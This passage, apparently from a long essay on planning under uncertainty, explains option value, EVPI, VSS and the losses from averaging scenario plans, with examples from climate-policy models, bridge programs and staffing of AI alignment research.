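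Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest, two-period version. Suppose developing the land brings 1 in the first period. In the second period, developed land is equally likely to be worth 10 or, if the environmental damage is bad, −8, and preserved land is worth nothing. Developing now has an expected value of 1 + (10 − 8)/2 = 2. Preserving the land now and developing it in the second period only if it turns out to be worth 10 has an expected value of 10/2 = 5.

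Neither scenario plan includes waiting. A landowner who knew that the land would be worth 10 would develop it now and collect the extra 1, and one who knew it would be worth −8 would never develop it. Under the blend, the landowner develops half the land now. Even if the landowner develops the other half later if the news is good, the blend is worth only 3.5.

Option value is the amount that a planner gains by choosing after learning instead of before. If A and B are the second-period payoffs of the two choices, it is

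E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]).

Option value can't be negative, because a planner can always ignore new information. For the land, it is 5 − 1 = 4. An analyst who replaces the uncertain benefits with their expected value misses this amount and develops the land at once. Fisher calls doing this seemingly irrational and admits to having done it. For Wallace's building, option value is 2.57 − 2.30 = 0.27. Without it, the empty building would be worth 0.30, and equipping at once would be the better plan.

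Fisher showed that this option value is the same quantity that economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck found in business investment, where a firm can build a factory now or wait to see what its product will sell for. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives three conditions for option value to matter: the future is uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse, and the planner will be able to learn more. Waiting doesn't help a planner who will learn nothing useful before having to commit.

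*Option Value and Flexibility* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) shows that a planner who expects to learn should not always commit less today. The classic result that learning favors committing less relies on a strict constraint, such as cleared forest that nobody can replant. If the planner can reverse the decision at a cost that rises smoothly, the prospect of learning may have no effect on the first decision, or may favor committing more. In one example, an investor chooses a portfolio, learns something about returns, and then adjusts the portfolio at a cost that depends only on the size of the adjustment. The prospect of learning has no effect on the first portfolio. Similarly, a large laboratory that can easily move researchers between projects could benefit from what it learns later but have no reason to staff its projects differently today.

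Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend the older result. They argue that it holds much more widely than its critics believe, and that the real exceptions are unusual and probably unimportant in practice. In one case they discuss, which is close to Wallace's building, a firm buys capital before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Unless workers can easily replace capital, the prospect of learning the price leads the firm to buy more capital today. They consider this only an apparent exception, and they distinguish flexibility from investing less.

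The landowner keeps the option open by doing nothing, whereas Wallace's firm has to spend 2 to create it. This difference matters for alignment work because a planner who takes "keep your options open" to mean "wait" could miss options that depend on early work, just as the firm would have no building to equip if it waited.

### Empty buildings in alignment work

General capacity that an organisation can use on different problems later is the alignment equivalent of an empty building. It might be a contract for computing power that doesn't specify the experiments, a team that can change subjects, or a legal entity with a board, a bank account and procedures for handling sensitive information but no settled programme. Each looks wasteful next to a plan for a known future, because an organisation that knew which problem would matter would hire specialists in it and buy exactly the computing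 power they needed.

Suppose one of two research problems will be decisive, and each is equally likely. A specialist contributes 10 units if their problem is the decisive one and nothing otherwise. A generalist contributes 8 units on either problem, but needs a year to learn it once the team knows which one matters. Each scenario plan hires only specialists, so the blend of those plans does too, and it yields 5 units a person on average, whereas hiring generalists would yield 8.

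This assumes that the generalists have their year. If the deadline comes first, they contribute nothing, while half of the specialists are already working on the right problem. Generalists are then better only if the chance of such an early deadline is below 37.5%. Flexible capacity is worth having only if it can be committed early enough for the work to have an effect before the deadline. Ord makes a related point in an essay for Forethought, where he expects events to significantly disrupt plans that come to fruition after transformative AI arrives.

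Wallace's firm should buy the equipment now if the chance of being unable to buy it later is more than about 3%. With the more uncertain price, either 0 or 9, the firm could accept a risk of up to about 26%. So the choice between specialised and general capacity depends on both the timeline and how much there is to learn in the time available.

The later commitment also has to be affordable. In Wallace's example, waiting adds 10% to the cost of the equipment, and the flexible policy stops being the best if waiting adds more than about 15%. Buying computing power late may add much more than that. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic had fallen back into an operating loss. Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026), an article on a business news site, lists $5 billion of short-term computing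 power as one of the main causes. The company said this computing power cost significantly more than the same capacity under multi-year contracts. This suggests that an alignment organisation should secure computing power early, like the building in Wallace's example, and decide later what to run on it.

The fullest argument for building general capacity is about governments. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the legal research organisation LawAI, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers to act later. They say this preparation shouldn't wait, because recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years. If governments start only when the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a measured response.

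Winter and Bullock compare two opposite visions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects the US government to take over development of the most powerful AI in a vast national project. Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer, wants to avoid centralised development and favours technologies that help defenders. An average of the two is hard to define, and half a national project might serve neither aim. But a government with good information, skilled staff and flexible powers would be better prepared for a national project and less likely to be forced into one by an emergency.

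They also argue that governments should spend almost without limit on such capacity, because even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. This is more plausible for a government than for an alignment organisation with a fixed budget, which has to compare an empty building with an equipped one. Sometimes the equipped one is better.

Research can also create general capacity. Forethought points out that work aimed at short timelines builds a community of researchers who could move to other problems if timelines turn out to be longer. But some work for long timelines has to start now, and a planner can't count on moving people to it later without a loss.

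Funders can create options by committing money in stages. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes this for research done largely by AI systems. A funder might begin with $5 million for a year and agree with the researchers in advance on what evidence would show that the method improves as spending rises. If that evidence appears, the next grant is about $14 million, and the one after that about $108 million. A funder who already knew whether the method would work at scale would skip the test, and would either fund the large-scale stage or spend nothing. If the chance of success were one in five, blending those two plans would put about $22 million into the large-scale stage before anyone knew whether the method worked. The post was written with short timelines in mind and allows only a few months between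 the later stages, so the large grant could still come in time.

In each of these cases, somebody has to think of the flexible plan before comparing it with the others. Wallace (2010) observes in *Stochastic programming and the option of doing it differently* that option theory can value only options that people have already identified, whereas stochastic programming can help find ones that nobody had noticed. In the guide for new AI safety researchers, readers choose among their scenario plans. A firm that followed this advice would choose the equipped building, worth 0.50, because the empty one would not be on its list.

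## What do the standard measures of information and hedging say about a blend?

In Wallace's building example, the blend earns 0.28 and the best policy earns 0.57. Applied studies often report two standard measures of how much a planner loses because of uncertainty. EVPI, the expected value of perfect information, compares the best policy with what a planner could achieve with foresight. VSS, the value of the stochastic solution, compares the best policy with a plan made for the average scenario. Neither measures how much a blend loses, but the calculations behind them can put a limit on that loss.

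### Four values and the gaps between them

Madansky (1959), in *Some Results and Problems in Stochastic Linear Programming*, distinguished "wait-and-see" situations, where the planner observes the uncertain quantities before deciding, from "here-and-now" situations, where the planner has to fix the first decision in advance and can adjust only the later ones.

Let f_s(x) be the payoff of first-stage decision x in scenario s, including whatever the planner gains by responding well later. As before, x_s is the best decision for scenario s. Four values matter here:

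- the wait-and-see value, W = Σ p_s f_s(x_s);
- the value of the optimised policy, V = the largest possible Σ p_s f_s(x);
- the value of the mean plan, M = Σ p_s f_s(x_m), where x_m is the best decision for the average scenario;
- the value of the blend, B = Σ p_s f_s(x_b), where x_b = Σ p_s x_s.

The three gaps are then

EVPI = W − V, VSS = V − M, and blending loss = V − B.

The second gap is the newest of the standard measures. In *The value of the stochastic solution*, Birge (1982) observed that people rarely used stochastic programs in practice because the programs were so complex, and that analysts who could not solve one exactly often estimated EVPI instead. Birge proposed estimating the benefit of solving the full problem instead of a simpler one that replaces the uncertain quantities with their averages.

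None of the gaps can be negative. In any one scenario, no decision does better than the best decision for that scenario, so f_s(x) ≤ f_s(x_s) for every x. Multiplying by the probabilities and adding up gives Σ p_s f_s(x) ≤ W. This holds for every decision, including the optimised one, so V ≤ W. The blend is one of the decisions that the planner could have chosen when looking for the largest expected value, so B ≤ V. The same argument gives M ≤ V. Therefore

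W ≥ V ≥ B.

The last step requires a feasible blend. If the blend breaks a constraint or calls for a fraction of something indivisible, neither B nor the blending loss exists. Madansky's 1960 paper *Inequalities for Stochastic Linear Programming Problems* states the ordering of W, V and M for costs, where the inequalities are reversed, and examines when some of the values are equal.

The table gives all of these quantities for Wallace's building, with the original price distribution and with the more uncertain one.

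| | Price anywhere from 0 to 9 | Price either 0 or 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait-and-see value | 1.39 | 2.50 |
| Optimised policy (empty building) | 0.57 | 1.40 |
| Mean plan (equipped building) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Blend | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| EVPI | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| VSS | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Blending loss | 0.29 | 1.15 |

In the first column the blending loss lies between the other two gaps, and in the second it is larger than both.

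### VSS tests a different plan

With the original prices, VSS is only 0.07, so a firm that would otherwise plan for the average price can reasonably decide that the full problem is hardly worth solving. But the loss from not solving it is four times as large if the firm would blend instead.

VSS can also be positive when the blend is perfect. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be two or eight years away, the best number of staff is the square of the number of years, and the curvature is 1 in both cases. The scenario plans are then 4 and 64 people, and the blend is 34, which is the best plan because the curvatures are equal. The plan for the average deadline of five years is 25 people, which is 9 too few, so VSS is ½ × 9² = 40.5.

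The two measures agree when the best plan is a linear function of the uncertain quantity, because the blend and the mean plan are then the same. Fearnhead gives an example in *Evaluating Solutions for Making Decisions Under Uncertainty*. A stallholder orders copies of two newspapers before knowing the day's demand, and throws away any that don't sell. Newspaper A costs £1.50 and sells for £3, and newspaper B costs £1.20 and sells for £4.20. Demand is equally likely to be 40 copies of A and 35 of B, 80 of A and 70 of B, or 120 of A and 105 of B.

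Each scenario plan orders exactly what will sell, so the blend is 80 copies of A and 70 of B. This is also the plan for average demand, and it earns £241 a day on average. The best order is 80 copies of A and 105 of B, which earns £248 a day on average. It has more of B because each copy earns so much when it sells that the stallholder should stock enough for the busiest days. VSS and the blending loss are therefore both £7 a day.

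VSS has no clear meaning when there is no average scenario to plan for. For example, if one of two research problems will turn out to be decisive, no possible world lies halfway between them. Deadlines do have an average, but it depends on whether the planner averages years or speeds of progress.

VSS also has to be calculated from the mean plan's expected payoff across all the scenarios. If demand were certain to be average, the stallholder's plan would earn £330, which is more than any real plan can expect to earn. Manandhar, Tarim and Walsh (2009), in *Scenario-based Stochastic Constraint Programming*, describe VSS as the value of the best plan minus this kind of payoff, and say it clearly can't be negative. By that definition, VSS for the newspapers would be £248 − £330 = −£82. The corresponding mistake with a blend is to average the scenario plans' payoffs as well as the plans, and treat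 the result as the blend's value. The result is actually the wait-and-see value, which for Wallace's building is five times what the blend is worth.

### EVPI measures the value of a forecast

Avriel and Williams (1970) explain in *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* that EVPI is an upper limit on what a planner should pay for a survey or other investigation that would reveal the outcome in advance. With the original prices, Wallace's firm should pay at most 0.82 to learn the price before it builds.

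This limit assumes that the firm would otherwise follow the best policy. If it would otherwise blend, learning the price raises its expected profit from 0.28 to 1.39, a gain of 1.11, but it could gain 0.29 of that without any forecast by switching to the best policy. The difference is larger for the ten-person team, for which knowing the deadline is worth 3 units if it follows the optimised policy and 13.2 if it blends. Of those 13.2 units, 10.2 come from no longer blending. A team that blends can therefore easily overestimate how much it needs better timeline forecasts.

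EVPI can be large when the blend loses nothing. Take a quadratic loss with the same curvature H in every scenario, so that f_s(x) = c_s − ½H(x − x_s)², where c_s is the payoff of the best plan for s. The wait-and-see value is the average of the c_s. The best single plan is the blend, x_b, and it falls short of the wait-and-see value by

EVPI = ½H Σ p_s (x_s − x_b)²,

which is half the curvature times the variance of the scenario plans. For the organisation choosing between 20 and 80 staff with a curvature of 1, the variance is 900 and EVPI is 450, although the blend loses nothing.

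Madansky's own example works the same way. A factory ships goods to an outlet at $1 apiece before it knows the demand, which is equally likely to be anything from 70 to 120. If it ships too few, it buys the rest near the outlet at $2 apiece. With foresight, the factory would ship exactly what the outlet needed, at an average cost of $95. Without foresight, if it ships x items, its expected cost in dollars is 107.5 + (x − 95)²/50, so it should ship 95. EVPI is $12.50. The blend is also 95 items, so the blending loss is zero.

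Madansky gives the factory only 100 items in stock, but the $95 figure does not account for this limit. With the limit, every scenario plan for demand above 100 ships only 100 items. The average cost with foresight rises to $99, which lowers EVPI to $8.50. The blend falls to 91 items, and its loss rises to $0.32.

The two measures can also change independently in the newspaper example, where EVPI is £330 − £248 = £82. If newspaper B sells for £3.60 instead of £4.20, a case Fearnhead considers, average profit with foresight falls to £288 and the best expected profit to £206, so EVPI is still £82. But ordering 80 and 70 is now as good as any other order, so the blending loss falls from £7 to zero.

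### A nearly worthless forecast and a costly blend

A low EVPI means that knowing the future would hardly help the planner, but a compromise that seems sensible can still be a poor plan. A small example shows why.

Suppose two scenarios are equally likely and a funder can divide its money among three options. A robust option pays 10 in both scenarios. Each of two specialised options pays 10.1 in one scenario and nothing in the other. (Half the money in an option brings half the payoff.)

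| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust option | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First specialised option | 10.1 | 0 | 5.05 |
| Second specialised option | 0 | 10.1 | 5.05 |
| Blend | 5.05 | 5.05 | 5.05 |

With foresight, the funder would always choose the right specialised option and earn 10.1. Without foresight, it should choose the robust option and earn 10, so EVPI is 0.1. But the scenario plans contain only specialised options, and the half-and-half blend earns 5.05, so the blending loss is 4.95, nearly fifty times EVPI.

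EVPI is small here because the robust option does almost as well as choosing with foresight. But the robust option is never quite the best in any one scenario, so the blend leaves it out and does badly. If the specialised options yield 10 + e instead of 10.1, EVPI is e and the blending loss is 5 − e/2. As e shrinks, EVPI falls towards zero while the blending loss rises towards 5, so no fixed multiple of EVPI bounds the blending loss in general.

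### What a planner can infer

The wait-and-see value is still useful, because the definitions imply that

W − B = EVPI + blending loss.

Since EVPI can't be negative, the blending loss is at most W − B. A planner can compute this bound without solving the joint problem, which may be the hard part. The planner needs only the payoff of each scenario plan in its own scenario to find the wait-and-see value W, and the payoff of the blend in every scenario to find its value B. If the blend achieves 95% of a positive wait-and-see value, no policy can improve on it by more than 5% of that value.

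A large limit is much less informative, because it may consist mostly of EVPI. The loss is 4.95 against a limit of 5.05 in the example with the robust option, 0.29 against 1.11 for Wallace's building with the original prices, and zero against 450 for the organisation choosing between 20 and 80 staff with equal curvature. To find out whether a blend is bad, the planner can score another plan over all the scenarios. In Wallace's example, the equipped building earns 0.50, so the blend's loss is at least 0.22.

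A second inference applies when EVPI is exactly zero. EVPI is the optimised plan's average shortfall, across scenarios, from the best plan for each one. No shortfall can be negative, so an average of zero means that every shortfall is zero and the optimised plan is a best plan in every scenario. If each scenario has only one best plan, the scenario plans are all identical, and the blend is that same plan.

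This inference can fail when plans tie, because a planner may write down a different best plan from the one that is best in every scenario. If the specialised options in the example with the robust option yield exactly 10, the robust option is a best plan in both scenarios and EVPI is zero. But a planner who considers the scenarios separately could pick a specialised option for each, and the blend would then lose 5.

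This can easily happen with timelines. In the earlier example with a 0.4 chance that the deadline comes too soon for any work to matter, hiring 80 people is a best plan either way, so EVPI is zero. But if the planner writes down zero staff for the early deadline and blends, the result is 48 people. With a curvature of 1 for the later deadline, this loses 0.6 × ½ × 32², or about 307. When several plans are equally good for one deadline, the planner could avoid this loss by choosing the one that does best for the others.

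Fearnhead thinks it is relatively common for EVPI to be zero while VSS is positive, and attributes this to the same kind of ties. Birge and Louveaux's textbook *Introduction to Stochastic Programming* (2011) has one short section on this case and another on the reverse.

### EVPI and VSS in three applied studies

Three recent studies found large differences between EVPI and VSS. In each, a planner invests before a disaster and responds after it. None tested a blend.

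| Study | Best plan | EVPI | VSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil-spill response (score, higher is better) | 1.99 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Maritime energy storage (cost) | 58,402 | 16 | 787 |
| Flood-proofing, $50 million budget (cost, $ million) | 555 | 121 | 210 |
| Flood-proofing, $300 million budget (cost, $ million) | 202 | 22 | 564 |
| Flood-proofing, $600 million budget (cost, $ million) | 10 | 10 | 755 |

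*A Two-Stage Stochastic Optimization Framework for Environmentally Sensitive Oil Spill Response* (Rahman, Kuhel and Novoa, 2025) models a planner who opens response stations in the Alaskan Arctic and later sends equipment from them to spills. It uses five scenarios of 17 spills each, one from historical records and four from random sampling. The score is higher for covering large spills and sensitive coasts, with costs subtracted. The best plan opens two of four candidate stations and scores 1.9855, the same as a planner with foresight. The mean plan scores 1.4659. It does worst in a scenario with only a 7% probability, where it scores 0.66 out of a possible 2.78.

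Rahman and colleagues conclude that better forecasts would add little and that money should go to infrastructure and logistics. Even with an EVPI of zero, a blend may not be safe, because their results contain a tie. In the fourth scenario, the mean plan scores 2.1935, the same as the best plan, so that scenario has two best plans, although the mean plan does worse in the other four. A planner who chose the mean plan for the fourth scenario would be averaging two different plans, and the average could call for a fraction of a station.

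*Securing the Flow* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) considers a country that imports oil, gas and fertilizer by sea, with a network modelled loosely on India's. The planner reserves transport routes and fills storage before knowing which of nine scenarios will occur, including a closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The best plan reserves 18 of 28 possible links, while the mean plan reserves 13 and costs 787 more (the VSS). Knowing the scenario in advance would save only 16 (the EVPI). With 27 and 81 scenarios, VSS was again about 1.6% of the cost and EVPI less than 0.03%. As in the example with the robust option, an EVPI this small is no evidence that a blend would do well.

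The flood study, *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience* (Toplu-Tutay, Hasenbein and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to testing a blend. It covers 3,752 hospitals and nursing homes in Texas, of which 122 flood in at least one of 27 equally likely storms. The planner decides how high a wall to build at each facility, and evacuates the patients if the water rises above it. As the budget grows from $50 million to $600 million, EVPI falls from $121 million to $10 million, because a planner who can protect nearly every facility gains little by knowing which storm will come. VSS rises from $210 million to $755 million over the same range. The plan for average flood depths leaves an expected cost of about $766 million at all three budgets, because those depths are too low to call for adequate walls.

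Their figures also imply roughly how a blend would do. With the largest budget, foresight would remove the entire cost, so each scenario plan fully protects every facility against that scenario's storm. If each plan builds walls only as high as its storm requires, averaging them over the 27 storms gives each facility a wall as high as its average flood depth. This is the mean plan again, apart from any rounding to whole feet. A nursing home that floods to ten feet in one storm and stays dry in the others would get a wall less than five inches high. The blend would therefore lose about $755 million, while EVPI is only $10 million.

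The scenario plans are still useful, because they contain the height that each facility needs in each storm. Maggioni and Wallace (2012), in *Analyzing the quality of the expected value solution in stochastic programming*, similarly argue that even when VSS is large, the mean plan may have the right structure, and a planner may be able to upgrade it instead of starting again. In Texas, a planner could give each facility the highest wall it has in any scenario plan, instead of the average. This would cost about $619 million, slightly more than the largest budget in the table, and would remove the flood losses in all 27 storms.

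## How have averaged optimal plans fared in climate policy and game playing?

Climate economics comes much closer to testing a blend directly than the studies of oil spills, shipping and floods did. For years, economists averaged the best policies from separate runs of a climate model, and later a few compared such averages with a policy optimised under uncertainty. Programs that play card games use a related shortcut, but they average the values of possible moves instead of averaging plans.

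### Averaged climate policies

Many climate economists use William Nordhaus's DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy) to estimate how far the world should cut its emissions and what carbon tax would achieve that. In the model, a single planner for the whole world divides each period's output between consumption, investment and abatement (cutting emissions). Emissions warm the climate, and warming reduces later output. The model finds the path with the highest total welfare over about three centuries.

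The standard version uses a single value for climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air) and for each parameter that turns warming into economic damage, though nobody knows these values precisely. The simplest way to account for this uncertainty was to draw the values at random many times, find the best policy for each draw, and average the policies. Economists then compared the average with the best policy for the mean parameters, and treated the difference as the effect of uncertainty.

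This average is a blend across climate sensitivities instead of deadlines. Lemoine and Rudik object that only the modeller is uncertain. The policymaker in each run knows the true sensitivity from the start, so no run includes a decision made under uncertainty. The runs can help show what perfect information would be worth, but not what to do without it. In a student thesis, *When DICE meets the dice*, de Raad (2017) accepts the method for the discount rate, which can reflect the modeller's own values, but not for facts about the climate that policymakers have yet to learn.

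### A direct comparison

*Risk and Aversion in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Crost and Traeger, 2010) compares this method with a version of DICE in which the uncertain parameter takes a new value every year and the policymaker has to choose consumption and abatement before seeing it. With eight possible values a year, there are more than a billion possible histories after ten years. The model finds a rule that gives the best choice for any date, stock of capital and amount of carbon in the air, rather than following each history separately.

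They also drew the parameter once per run, solved the model as if that value were certain, and averaged the results over many runs. The averaged policy was "surprisingly close" to the policy from the full model, which they thought strengthened the case for earlier studies that had relied on averaging. But the average did not describe a possible future. In one comparison, it had slightly higher temperatures but lower damage in the first part of the century than a path that could really happen. Crost and Traeger point out that this combination is impossible. It can appear in the average because averages of runs need not obey the model's equations, even though each run does.

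Crost and Traeger were more critical of averaging in a later paper, *Optimal climate policy* (2013), which focused on uncertainty about damage. They found that averaging got the size of the effect of uncertainty wrong and could even get its sign wrong, suggesting that uncertainty was a reason to do more when it was really a reason to do less, or the reverse.

The two findings are compatible, because an average can be close to the best policy and still be misleading about how uncertainty affects that policy. In Lemoine and Rudik's version of DICE, the best tax for 2005 is $7.80 per ton of carbon dioxide if climate sensitivity is known, and $7.87 if it is uncertain. If averaging gave $7.75, it would be within 2% of the right tax, but it would suggest that uncertainty justifies a lower tax. A government that needs only a rough figure could accept this error, but it would matter much more to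 someone deciding whether uncertainty is a reason to act sooner.

It is hard to guess in advance whether uncertainty will raise or lower the best level of abatement, because that depends on where the uncertainty enters the model. In DICE, damage is a coefficient times the temperature rise raised to a power, normally 2. In their 2010 model, Crost and Traeger made either the coefficient or the power uncertain, with roughly the same range of damage at 3°C of warming. Uncertainty about the power raised the best level of abatement substantially, while uncertainty about the coefficient slightly lowered it. The model divides output by one plus the damage, so each further increase in the coefficient removes a little less output than the one before. A wider spread of coefficients therefore lowers the expected loss, while a wider spread of powers raises it because damage grows quickly as the power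 increases.

Averaging can also give contradictory advice. In the 2013 comparison, it could recommend a policy that was stricter in its abatement rate but less strict in its spending on abatement. Lemoine and Rudik describe the reverse, less abatement with more spending. This can happen in DICE because the share of output spent on abatement rises with the 2.8th power of the share of emissions cut. Suppose the optimal cut is 20% in one draw, 60% in another that is equally likely, and 41% under the mean parameters. The average cut is 40%, so it seems that uncertainty justifies slightly less abatement. But average spending is about 50% higher than the cost of a 41% cut, because the 60% cut is so expensive. That budget would pay for a cut of nearly 48%, so a government that received both averages would have two different policies and no reason to prefer either.

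### Why the average differs from the best policy

The two conditions under which averaging works come from a short derivation by Lemoine and Rudik. Let e be today's emissions and u′(e) the marginal benefit of emitting more. Let C_s be the later cost of one more unit of emissions if the climate sensitivity is s, and p_s the probability of that sensitivity. A policymaker who knows s emits until u′(e) = C_s. One who doesn't know s uses the average cost instead, and emits until u′(e) = Σ p_s C_s.

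Write g(C) for the emissions at which the marginal benefit equals C. Then

- the average of the scenario plans is Σ p_s g(C_s);
- the best plan is g(Σ p_s C_s).

These are equal if g is a straight line and if C_s has the same value in both expressions.

The line is straight only if the third derivative of utility is zero. That derivative is usually positive, so marginal benefit falls steeply at first and then more slowly. The average of g(C_s) is then higher than g of the average cost, so the blend emits too much. The earlier staffing problem with logarithmic returns went wrong for the same reason. A positive third derivative also leads people to save more when their future income becomes less certain. Averaging leaves out this kind of precaution because each separate run contains no uncertainty.

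C_s can differ between the two expressions because the cost of today's emissions depends on how well people respond later. Suppose the marginal benefit of emissions is linear, 10 − e, where e is the number of units emitted. With the right flood defences, each unit costs 1 if climate sensitivity is low and 5 if it is high. The scenario plans are then to emit 9 and 5 units, and with equal odds the blend is 7. This is also the best plan if people will learn the sensitivity in time to build the right defences. If they won't, and their defences turn out too weak for a high sensitivity, each unit costs 9 in that case instead of 5. The average cost is then 5, so the best plan is to emit 5 units. The blend is still 7 because each scenario plan is based on costs with the right defences.

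People are unlikely to learn the sensitivity that quickly. The temperature varies naturally from year to year, so one more observation can't establish the true value. De Raad reports an estimate that it will not become certain this century.

Slow learning also affects the best policy, and averaging can't capture that either. When Lemoine and Rudik's policymaker expects to learn about climate sensitivity over time, the best tax for 2005 rises from $7.87 to $8.52, which accounts for 65 of the 72 cents that uncertainty adds in all. Part of the effect of learning lowers the tax, because higher emissions can reveal the sensitivity sooner, which gives the policymaker a reason to emit slightly more that someone who already knew the sensitivity wouldn't have.

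These effects are small in DICE, and their direction varies between models. De Raad built a version in which climate sensitivity can take three values at each of eight stages, and found that optimal abatement was slightly lower than in the standard model. He attributed this to a damage function that can't represent catastrophes. De Raad's thesis also reproduces an earlier comparison in which averaging led to too little abatement.

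Separate runs that leave out uncertainty can still be useful if someone corrects for the omission. Jensen and Traeger derived a formula in *Pricing Climate Risk* that estimates the effect of uncertainty from such runs, and they found only small errors when they checked it against a full stochastic version of DICE.

### Fixed paths and feedback policies

Economists averaged policies partly because the full problem is so hard to compute. A modeller can instead propose one path of emissions, calculate the welfare it produces under many random draws, and look for the path with the highest average. This averages payoffs rather than plans, so it handles today's uncertainty correctly. Lemoine and Rudik note that neither averaging plans nor averaging payoffs is in principle much harder than solving the model without uncertainty. Computational difficulty is therefore a poor reason to average plans.

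This second method is weak because it commits the policymaker at the start to every later level of emissions. Lemoine and Rudik call the result an "open-loop" policy, or a fixed path. A feedback policy sets emissions according to what has happened so far, such as how much the planet has warmed. It can do better than a fixed path whenever the policymaker learns something useful along the way.

With AI deadlines, the best fixed schedule is as good as the best feedback policy if the only thing the planner will ever learn is that the deadline has not yet arrived. The later part of the schedule matters only if the deadline hasn't come, so the planner doesn't need to respond to that news. The ten-person team, for example, could write down its best policy, two years of quick work and then slow work, as a fixed schedule today and still achieve 35 units.

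This equivalence doesn't hold for other kinds of news. Suppose only one of two slow projects will turn out to be useful, and the team will learn which one after two years. Each person who switches to a slow project contributes 2.5 units by the long deadline, as before, but only if it is the useful one. A feedback policy still achieves 35 units, but a fixed schedule achieves only 27.5 because the team has to choose the project today.

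### Averaging over clairvoyance

A bridge program can't see all the other players' cards. A common method is to deal the unseen cards at random many times, consistent with what the program has seen, and solve each deal as if all the cards were face up. The program then averages the results for each card it could play now and plays the one with the highest average. Computer scientists call this averaging over clairvoyance because, as the course slides *Stochastic and Partially Observable Games* explain, it treats the game as fully visible to the players once the cards have been dealt.

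The program doesn't average plans, and in a card game it couldn't. If the king is the best card in 60% of the deals and the two is the best in the other 40%, there is no card that is six-tenths king. Instead, the program scores each card in every deal, including the deals in which that card is a bad choice. Let Q_s(a) be the payoff from making move a now and then playing with full knowledge of scenario s. The program picks the move with the largest

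Σ p_s Q_s(a).

The weights are therefore on values, where they belong. What remains wrong is that Q_s(a) includes foresight after the first move.

The example of a traveller choosing between three roads shows the consequences. The first road leads to a guaranteed prize of 8. The second leads to a fork where one branch has a prize of 10 and the other has nothing, and the traveller doesn't know which is which. The third leads to the same fork but passes a signpost that shows the right branch, and this detour reduces the prize by 1.

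| Road | Score when averaging over clairvoyance | True expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Certain prize | 8 | 8 |
| Fork without a signpost | 10 | 5 |
| Fork with a signpost | 9 | 9 |

The method picks the second road because the traveller finds the prize in every imagined world, by going left at the fork in half of them and right in the other half. But a real traveller can't tell these worlds apart, so they must make the same choice in all of them. This error is called strategy fusion, a term from Frank and Basin's research on bridge in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (1996; journal version 1998). In stochastic programming terms, the method violates non-anticipativity after the first move.

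The method also ignores the value of the signpost. As the game developer AI Factory (2013) explains, a program that treats hidden information as known assigns no value to gathering it. In the example, the method counts the detour as a waste of 1 unit, although the detour makes the third road the best of the three.

Strategy fusion causes serious errors in bridge. *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998) tested several methods on a large set of problems from an expert text. Sampling deals and solving each one with all the cards visible found the right strategy in 66% of the problems. The best alternative, which reduces the credit for results that depend on knowing the hidden cards, solved more than 95% and exposed five errors in the expert text.

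### Where the shortcut works

Despite this flaw, the strongest bridge programs have relied on the method for years, as have programs for the German card game skat. In 2008, Sungwook Yoon and others applied a similar method, called hindsight optimisation, to automated planning, where the uncertainty comes from chance events instead of hidden cards. The planner draws the future chance events in advance, finds the best plan for each draw, averages the value of each possible first action across the draws, takes the action with the highest average, and repeats the process from the new situation. Yoon, Ruml and colleagues, in *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for On-line Probabilistic Planning*, describe the method's success as surprising, although it needs a great deal of computing.

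The method often works because only differences in how much it overrates the options can change the choice. A first move's score exceeds its true value by the amount that perfect foresight would be worth after that move. For the three roads, this excess is 0, 5 and 0. If it were 5 for all three, the traveller would pick the best road. The loss from using the method can't exceed the excess for the chosen move minus the excess for the best one, which here is 5 − 0 = 5. The actual loss is 9 − 5 = 4.

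The excess is also small when the uncertainty will soon be resolved. In bridge and skat, each trick reveals more cards, so the program soon has much of the information that its calculation assumed. In poker, a player's cards can stay hidden until the hand is over, and the strongest programs use other methods. Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave reduce strategy fusion by delaying the point in the game from which the calculation assumes full information. If the traveller's calculation assumed foresight only after the choice at the fork, it would value the second road correctly at 5.

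The method is exact when all the uncertainty disappears right after the first decision. The ten-person team will know the real deadline after two years, so the method leads it to the optimised policy, which is worth 35 units, compared with 24.8 for the blend. Wallace's firm will know the price before it decides about later equipment, so the method leads it to choose the empty building, which no blend can include. The success of card-playing programs is therefore not evidence for blending plans.

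### What carries over to AI deadlines

The criticism of averaged climate policies applies directly to averaging plans for different deadlines. The averaged plan is therefore a poor guide to whether uncertainty about timelines is a reason to spend more or less now. Its parts may also be inconsistent. If an organisation averages its budgets and staff numbers separately, the average budget may be too large or too small for the average number of staff.

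The small errors in the 2010 comparison are much less reassuring for alignment work, where a research programme that finishes a year after the deadline may be worth nothing. In DICE, abatement can take any value in a range, the climate changes slowly, and the policymaker can correct a mistake a year later, so a slightly wrong tax does only slightly more harm.

The uncertainty also takes a different form. Crost and Traeger's parameter takes a new value every year, so good and bad years partly cancel out over a century. They describe this as the opposite extreme from averaging, in which one draw applies forever and the policymaker knows it at once. They place the truth somewhere in between. An AI deadline is also in between, because there is only one, as in a single run of the averaged model, but the planner doesn't know it at the start.

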